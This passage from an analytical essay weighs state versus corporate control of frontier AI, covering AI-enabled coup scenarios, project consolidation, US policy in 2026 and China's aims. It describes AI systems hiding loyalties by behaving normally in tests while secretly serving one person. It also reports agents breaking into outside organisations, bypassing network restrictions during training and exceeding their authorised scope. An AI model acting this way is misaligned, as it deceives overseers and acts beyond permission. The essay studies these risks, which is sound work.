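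The economist Noah Smith is more worried about individuals. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he imagines an angry teenager who gets round the safeguards on a commercial AI agent and has it arrange the production of a lethal virus. He proposes regulating AI agents as weapons. A government project would not deal with this danger, because somebody would still have to decide who may use the weaker systems on sale to the public.

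### The state's monopoly on force

A more basic argument for state control applies even if governments are no safer or more competent than companies. The technology analyst Ben Thompson made it in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every reason to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must leave the final decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

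Smith argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force, because it cannot enforce its laws or protect its citizens if a private militia could defeat it. Private citizens may not own nuclear bombs, and many people in the industry expect frontier AI to be at least as powerful as one. Smith writes that Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth" if Anthropic alone had a superintelligence that obeyed it, and that if several companies each had one, their leaders would be warlords. He concludes that AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

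Thompson told an interviewer that he was describing how governments behave, not endorsing the Pentagon's conduct, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026). Wiblin (2026), the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the essay still slips from predicting what a powerful government will do to telling people to accept it. He adds that a government that really feared private superweapons would regulate every lab and ask Congress for new laws, instead of punishing a single company over its contract. That is a fair criticism of the Pentagon, but Smith's principle could be correct even if officials acted for other reasons.

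Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, makes a democratic version of the argument. In a post that Stratechery quotes, he asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He says that even a simple rule allowing autonomous weapons only for defence raises the question of what counts as defensive, and that a company that set the rule would want a say in the answer. Wiblin accepts this as a reason for the government to end a contract and find another supplier, but he argues that people in a democracy must also be free to refuse work they consider immoral without facing ruin.

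Ball partly agrees with Luckey. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he notes that military contracts often restrict how the armed forces may use a product. For example, Starlink's contract may exclude certain countries, and a jet's warranty may cover only certain conditions. He considers these technical limits, and thinks companies probably should not impose limits on policy. In his view, the proper way to restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons is to pass a law, but he doubts that Congress still works well enough to do so. He warns that government control is not the same as democratic control, and that the gap between them is growing.

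One problem with comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that a bomb is useful only as a weapon, whereas AI might do much of the work in an economy. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to industrialisation instead, as summarised in Web Directions' *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*. Governments did not take over every factory just because some could make shells, and he similarly wants them to regulate specific destructive uses of AI. He also fears that a leader could abuse a law based on a vague term such as "catastrophic risk". His comparison works well for AI that needs factories before it can do harm, but less well for a system that could disable a country's defences by itself.

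The principle also requires less than Smith infers from it. The sociologist Max Weber, who made the idea famous in 1919, defined the state by its claim to a monopoly on legitimate force. A state can permit armed guards and private weapons factories without losing that monopoly, as long as it can still make their owners obey. A reader quoted by Noahpinion points out that the military could cut the power to Amodei's data centres. While that remains true, the state has its monopoly. It must make sure it can always stop a lab, which may require inspectors and secure control over the data centres' power supply, but it does not have to direct the lab's research or decide what the AI is used for.

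If nobody outside a lab could shut its AI down, the state would need to take command of it, but might no longer be able to. Smith's argument is therefore strongest as a reason to act early. It also raises an international problem that he does not resolve. An AI that could defeat any army would threaten other countries' monopolies on force equally whether the American government or Amodei commanded it. An official in Delhi who accepted Smith's reasoning would have grounds to oppose control by either.

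### How AI could enable a coup

The main argument against state control is that it could give a few people too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a country. It covers company executives as well as heads of state and military officers, so its warning applies to private control too.

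The simplest way AI could enable a coup is through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state could replace soldiers with robots and officials with AI systems that would follow all his orders, even illegal ones. He would then no longer need the human cooperation that past coups depended on.

Hidden loyalties would let someone without that authority do something similar. An executive or engineer might train a system to behave normally in tests while secretly serving him. If that system helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might then install the system throughout its armed forces without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis.

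A small group could also have exclusive access to the best systems. During an intelligence explosion, the leaders of one lab might be able to set millions of AI workers to planning, hacking and designing weapons while everyone else had much weaker AI. They would not need to corrupt any system the government used.

A government project would make some of these routes easier and others harder. Officials would supervise the project's leaders, who might therefore find it harder to act unnoticed. But a president who directed the project would combine legal command of the armed forces with exclusive access to the best AI. If private labs develop the AI, these powers stay separate, at least until one lab pulls far ahead or the president forces the labs to obey.

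Racing makes the danger worse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state hurrying to build superintelligence in secret cannot let the public take part in deciding how to use it. The Manhattan Project is a worrying model because most members of Congress did not know about it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to oversee his project and the Senate to confirm its leaders. He also expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the initial danger has passed, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build airliners. But the people who would have to declare the danger over would lose power by doing so.

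Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that would help under either arrangement. Developers should train AI systems to refuse to assist with coups, and independent experts should check the systems for hidden loyalties. No small group should have sole use of the most powerful systems. The evidence is theoretical, since nobody has carried out an AI-assisted coup. But the mechanisms do not require a stronger AI than the one Aschenbrenner expects to win the race, so anyone who accepts his forecast has reason to take them seriously.

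### One Western project or several

Governments could supervise several competing labs or merge them into one project. Forethought compares the two options for Western countries and finds arguments on both sides of nearly every question.

| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | There are no rival labs to beat | Regulation can also slow a race, and rivals scrutinise each other's systems |
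| Racing with China | Pooling chips could lengthen the Western lead | China might merge its own labs, or try to slow the West by blockading Taiwan |
| Theft of weights | There are fewer security systems to defend, with more money for each | One large project would attract earlier and more serious attacks |
| Abuse of power | Careful design could limit what the project may do | Rivals can expose wrongdoing, and they have to sell good AI to everyone else |

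The gain from pooling chips is easy to overrate. Berg and Ho's four- to fivefold increase equals about seven months of progress at the current growth rate of effective compute. That would more than double a four-month lead over China, but the gain would come only once, disruption from the merger could use up much of it, and China could pool its chips too.

Spies may need to steal the weights of only one project. If each of three projects independently has a 10% chance of losing its weights to spies, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. A single project is therefore safer unless the extra attention it draws from spies raises its risk above 27%. The same reasoning applies to loss of control, since a superintelligence that escaped from any project would endanger everyone. The case for a single project is weaker here, though, because labs that train their systems in similar ways are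 likely to make the same mistakes.

Having several AGI projects means more people might attempt a coup, but each would face stronger opposition. Suppose the head of any project has a 10% chance of attempting a coup, and the head of a single project would succeed half the time. The chance of a successful coup is then 5%. With three projects, the risk is lower only if opposition from rivals cuts each attempt's chance of success from 50% to less than about 17%.

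Competing AGI projects might well protect against an attack by any one of them while their systems are similar, because the others could detect and resist it. If one project pulled far ahead, its rivals would offer little protection. So the more decisive the race is, the less safety several competitors provide, unless the government also limits how far ahead one of them can get.

Forethought suggests ways to do this. The leader could be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the current pace, a tenfold gap is 10 or 11 months of progress, and the main followers are already closer than that. The weights rule would begin to matter in an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could exceed the tenfold limit. But selling the weights to prevent abuse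 of power could also make theft easier, because more copies would be within reach of spies.

The research note concludes that merging the labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. It depends partly on its authors' estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship to get a project that could pause.

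How a government organizes AGI development may matter more than the number of projects. It could limit a single project to training and testing models, and let private companies adapt them and sell access. Or it could leave development to several companies but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. In either case, the state would be a central player without having sole use of the most capable AI.

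Governments could also share control of a project with their allies, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. Aschenbrenner's model for a democratic coalition is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against other countries without each other's consent. But Britain, the junior partner, lost access to American nuclear research under a law Congress passed in 1946, and had to build a bomb by itself. An ally that wanted a lasting say over superintelligence would need something it could withhold, as the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips.

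## The United States government's role from 2024 to 2026

The United States is the best place to test the prediction that governments will take charge, because most frontier labs are American. The table divides the development of advanced AI into six functions and shows who made the main decisions about each in 2026.

| Function | Who decided in 2026 | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for development | Companies and their investors | The government gave tax breaks and bought AI services |
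| Owning the labs | Private shareholders | The government owned part of a chipmaker, Intel, but no frontier lab |
| Securing the models | Companies | Officials obtained voluntary promises and began to design a reporting system |
| Deciding on training and release | Companies, except for 19 days in June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models |
| Controlling exports | The federal government | Nvidia lobbied to sell more chips to China |
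| Negotiating abroad | The federal government | OpenAI formed a partnership with NATO |

### Money and ownership

In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies and their investors were to supply the money. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $800 million in one year, it would have been about 0.1% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

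Trump's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, described a race for global dominance in AI but left the companies to run it. The government mainly removed obstacles. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, the plan and its accompanying executive orders fast-tracked data centre expansion. The plan also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing power in a national emergency, a less noticed proposal that would matter more in a decisive race.

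The government also helps pay for data centres through the tax system. Under a rule called bonus depreciation, companies can deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it instead of over several years. This delays their tax bills, much like an interest-free loan, but the companies still choose what to build.

The Genesis Mission is a government project to use AI for scientific research, not to develop AGI, though it is the federal initiative that sounds most like the "Manhattan Project-like program" the USCC had asked Congress to fund. Trump's executive order of November 2025 compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project but provided no new money. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI could speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials.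 The frontier AI labs joined as partners.

The US government has been willing to own shares in technology companies. It took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, but it has not taken one in a frontier lab. Anthropic instead sold shares to the public in November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter.

### Promises about security

The government had a stronger legal right to information about frontier models in 2024 than it did two years later. An executive order from President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

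The main replacement is a voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference at the event for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, have an independent committee oversee those teams, and work with outside auditors, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz).

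Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee at each company review compliance by that date. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of data centres, were not on the list.

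An auditor hired by a lab can find problems the lab missed. But the lab can replace the auditor, and the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run if the audit goes badly.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, on 4 October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order, signed on the same day as the accord, that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use. The administration now calls AI of any kind "super intelligence", so the task force's name does not mean that officials expect superintelligence soon.

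Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, takes part from outside. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that the force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

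Trump's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to him on the risks of AI and the possible harm from regulating it too much. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes three committees, on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Jay Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the force relies on existing laws. It did not discuss new ones at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force will not operate as a research laboratory.

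The Super Intelligence Force's warnings have been stronger than its powers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is designing a system for labs to tell the government about hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require such reports. A legal requirement would restore part of what the government gave up in January 2025.

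Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), might also let the AI industry set up its own regulator, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American brokers already have such a body, FINRA, which can fine or expel them. These penalties work because the law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA and the SEC supervises its rules. A similar body for AI would be much weaker if labs could leave.

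Two days after the midterm elections, the Justice Department set up a separate task force to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI. Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". Forethought recommended roughly this approach, guarding the labs while leaving them in private hands, as an alternative to merging them.

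### The order against Fable 5

The government came closest to controlling a frontier model on 12 June 2026, when it directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day.

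A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees and its foreign customers in the country. Anthropic did not try to separate its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too.

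National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had written a broader rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

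Anthropic obeyed but objected. It said the letter did not explain the concern in detail, and that officials had described only one narrow method, asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that defenders used them for this every day. It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before releasing it. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a commercial interest in minimising the problem. If the account is accurate, the government helped test a model, let the company release it and then blocked it over a weakness that rival models shared.

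*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode weakens the claim that Washington lacks the means to act quickly, since the government took a leading model off the market in an evening without a new law or a court case. But the order applied only to access and did not tell Anthropic to stop training or hand over its weights. Under the directive, the company's American researchers could still have used the models to build better ones. In a race that a lab could win through internal research, that use matters more than sales.

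Repeating the order would harm AI labs. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers and that the United States attracts more of the most talented ones than any other country. A long ban on foreign nationals would therefore shut some of a lab's best people out of its best model. Officials would find it hard to keep secrets from foreign researchers and still benefit fully from their work.

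The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 had shown that the government also had power as a customer. It could punish the company for refusing its terms, although a judge called the attempt troublesome. Segal concludes that whether the firms or the state should govern AI "remains to be answered".

### Pauses the companies chose

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI itself decided how much to slow down. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused the rest of the tool-based training, testing and running of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay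 within its authorised scope. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, said in August that it had halted external tests of their hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Aschenbrenner thought that commercial rivals would not slow down together when safety required it. They did slow down, but separately and after embarrassing accidents, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to go on. This probably had little effect on the race. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had two new models.

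The companies have since accepted more scrutiny than the law requires. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab to check its models. Amodei published a second essay on pacing frontier AI development that set out five things legislation should include. In late 2026 the head of a leading lab was asking for binding rules and the president opposed them, whereas in Aschenbrenner's story an alarmed government imposes itself on the labs.

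### Exports and diplomacy

Washington has the most control over who may buy American chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The government made these decisions, though Nvidia's lobbying may have influenced them.

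These chip sales to China are hard to reconcile with a belief that the race is decisive. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would not let its main rival buy the means to catch up in return for a quarter of the sale price. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits, and supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That argument makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, where market share matters, but much less sense if the contest could end within a few years, because chips sold in 2026 would still be running then.

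Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "The risk of not being first is high". But a government can believe that being first is valuable without believing that it is decisive, and the chip sales fit the weaker belief better.

The government also conducts most of the diplomacy, including talks with China about AI safety. The labs have their own international partnerships, such as OpenAI's with NATO and Anthropic's joint testing with the British government, but neither company can sign a treaty or promise that its competitors will comply with one.

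### State laws and the midterm elections

The binding rules for frontier labs come mostly from individual American states. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law requires labs to get permission before training or releasing a model.

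The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will continue to set the standard companies must meet.

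Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. From January, the new majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which could help the government learn what the labs are doing. House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before models are released.

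Such audits would take some control over releases away from the labs, but Democrats cannot enact them alone. According to Novak's early count, they had won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, with two Senate and 25 House races undecided. Even if they won all of those, they would have 56 senators and 277 representatives, and would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 13 Republican representatives. *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also points to the veto as a limit on what the election will change.

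The election had a more immediate effect on data centres. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict them, IBTimes Australia reports, and the governor-elect of Texas has called for a moratorium on new ones. Goldman Sachs told investors that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity. A government that can refuse building permits has power over who develops AI. But the campaign against data centres was largely about electricity bills and had little to do with winning a race. A moratorium might well shorten the American lead over China.

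The companies had tried to influence the result. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that had raised more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, which wants more regulation. Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, so spending on this scale did not protect the industry from a hostile Congress.

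### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology have done better than his predictions about government, though most of the latter are not yet due.

| Forecast | Due | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Met in mathematics |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Met if Nvidia's chip sales count |
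| A frightening demonstration alarms officials | Before the government project | Partly met |
| Washington's mood turns sombre | 2026 or 2027 | Partly met, more in Congress than in the White House |
| A government project is under way | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, and none had begun |
| The leading labs merge and move to a secure site | With the project | No sign of it |
| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | With the project | No sign of it |
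| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due |

AI has probably exceeded his forecast in mathematics, though mathematics suits AI unusually well. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

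Several alarming demonstrations in 2026 each produced a limited response. Concern about Fable 5 led to an order that lasted 19 days. A voluntary accord followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In early December, the National Security Agency and two other federal offices issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking codes, and the government and major technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. The White House said that AI companies' discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Officials treated these events as security problems to manage with the companies, not as a reason to take the technology away from them.

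The public was more worried. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Their concern could become the pressure for action that Aschenbrenner expected, though he thought it would come from generals and intelligence officials rather than voters angry about their electricity bills.

### Late arrival or company control

The record can be read as showing a government that is late to take a central role but has begun to do so. Roosevelt's uranium committee had little money and achieved little, yet about three years after its first meeting, the Army was building the plants to make a bomb. The Super Intelligence Force could turn out to be the committee's equivalent. Its report is due in February, the companies' first deadlines fall around the new year, and a Congress inclined to investigate takes office in January. The June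 directive also suggests that officials could take further control within hours if something frightened them enough.

On the other reading, the companies still make the decisions that matter, and nothing in the record shows them losing that control. If the government were arriving late, its powers should build up gradually, as Cheng and Katzke predicted in their account of soft nationalisation. Instead, Washington has given up powers as well as gained them. It required reports on training runs in 2024 but stopped in 2025, and it imposed controls on a model in June 2026 but lifted them by July. The accord and the Force added meetings, audits and deadlines, but no official gained authority over what a lab trains.

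The second reading describes 2026 better. The companies decided who would build the most capable AI and chose most of the security measures. They shared decisions about its use with their customers, including the Pentagon. The federal government controlled the sale of chips abroad and showed, on one occasion, that it could interrupt the sale of a model at home. It could quickly become a central player if it used that power often.

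Aschenbrenner's forecast that the project will begin in 2027 or 2028 could still come true, but it depends heavily on Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. Trump has opposed binding rules, and Democrats are too few to override his veto. If he changed his mind, he could order new export controls or invoke the Defense Production Act without Congress, though he would need Congress for the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects.

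Zvi wrote in November that, on current trends, superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year. If they did, the government would have about nine months between the Force's report and their arrival. It could issue many directives like the one in June in that time, but would probably need longer to merge several labs and move their staff to a secure site.

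## China and the other states

Companies made most of the important decisions about American AI in 2026. If states are nevertheless racing to superintelligence, the evidence should be easiest to find in China, whose government has more power over its companies and has published national plans for AI since 2017.

### Beijing's plans

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu dates American fears of losing an AI race with China to that plan, but finds little sign in later documents that Beijing is pursuing superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, raise growth and ease the country's demographic problems.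 The targets the State Council set for it in August 2025 are for adoption: more than 70% of potential users should have AI agents and devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This commitment is cautious, and it is also ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those technologies made countries richer by spreading through their economies, as in Ding's theory, and did not let the first country to have them dominate the others.

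The government's actions are better evidence than its plans. Lu reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state-led AGI project would need. China also seems in no hurry to buy American chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it is allowed to buy from the company, because it was trying to develop its own. A government that expected a decisive race to end within a few years would want every chip it could get. The low orders make more sense in a long rivalry, where independence from American suppliers is worth some delay. Bessent had a political reason to play down Chinese demand for chips that his government had approved for sale,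 so his remark is weaker evidence than published sales figures would be.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Beijing's aims, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

### What the Chinese labs want

Several Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Lu notes that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, describing superintelligence as the eventual goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who funded its early research from his hedge fund, said in 2024 that his problem was getting advanced chips, not money.

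Most of these companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of Zhipu's money came from funds owned by city governments, so public and private ambitions are not always easy to separate.

In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues that Chinese developers are competing in other races, for efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", which means putting AI into robots and other machines. He attributes this to the constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities.

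These races partly overlap with the one to AGI. A developer that learns to train good models on few chips could train better ones with more chips. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think AGI will need a body. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. If AGI does need a body, work on robots is also work on AGI. China would also be competing in the decisive race if a country could dominate the others through factories and rapid growth, even if nobody in Beijing was thinking about superintelligence.

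The Chinese government has more control over its labs than the US government has over American ones. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment, largely a check on political content, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. In 2026 Beijing blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures had then delayed the model. In that case the state slowed one of its best labs for the sake of self-reliance, which is hard to reconcile with a national race to AGI.

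### How much silence proves

A government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance might not announce it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing has a secret project to build it. Suppose also that the probability of published plans not mentioning such a project is, say, 80% if it exists and 95% if it does not. After finding no mention of one, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 27%.

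Pooled computing power is harder to hide, so its absence is more informative. If a real project had a 60% chance of being detected through its chips and data centres, finding no trace of one would lower the estimated probability that it exists to about 13%. The inputs are invented, but they show why an official plan that omits AGI should reassure Washington less than an inventory of chips that shows no sign of a project. A careful analyst could still be worried, since 13% is a large risk if winning the race would be decisive.

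Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Beijing could also take over the work at Alibaba or DeepSeek if either came close to AGI, even without having planned a project of its own. Beijing's present aims are therefore a better guide to the next year or two than to the end of the race.

TAG24 reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Theft on that scale would show that China wants to catch up, but a country might steal AI for its commercial value without expecting AI to be decisive.

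### Who promoted the idea of a race

In *When the chips are down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that American technology companies and investors used the story of a race with China to get policies they wanted. In an article for Transformer that draws heavily on the paper, Lu traces the story through advertisements, essays, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and submissions to the government, and compares what people said with their contracts, investments and ties to officials.

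The earliest example involving AGI dates from 2017, when, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it to support every proposal, including weaker copyright restrictions on training data.

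Whether a government trying to beat China should sell or withhold chips depends on what the race is for. Some Biden officials worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic supported such controls. Several of Trump's advisers do not expect AGI soon. David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, which is an argument for selling chips abroad. Nvidia agreed with him.

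Lu documents that people with something to gain told the story and had access to those in power, but this doesn't show how differently officials would have acted without them. China's 2017 plan was real, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 would have alarmed Washington whatever the lobbyists said. The article also discloses a conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres that Lu thinks helped shape Biden's policy, though this gave Lu a reason to go easier on them.

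A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, and Lu accepts that some believers in the race are sincere. The case against the race story therefore has to rest on the evidence about China. That evidence supports the claim that Chinese labs are close behind, by about four to seven months, but not the claim that Beijing has organised a race to AGI in order to dominate the world.

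Alexandr Wang's example suggests that such beliefs can change. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he told Trump in a full-page advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". By November 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he then wrote in a published essay that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior superintelligence.

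### How a belief can start a race

The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany gave up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, and by the end of 1944 an American intelligence mission had found documents showing how little Germany had achieved. The United States finished its bomb anyway. Its effort to beat Germany had helped to start a race with the Soviet Union, which had followed the work through spies and hurried to build its own bomb.

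The same thing could happen in a stag hunt, where a state prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Suppose that each state needs to be more than 50% confident, and that Beijing is 70% confident in American restraint. Beijing then reads official statements about an American race for dominance, and its confidence falls to 40%, so it starts to race. Washington sees this and concludes that it was right about China, although its own statements caused the change.

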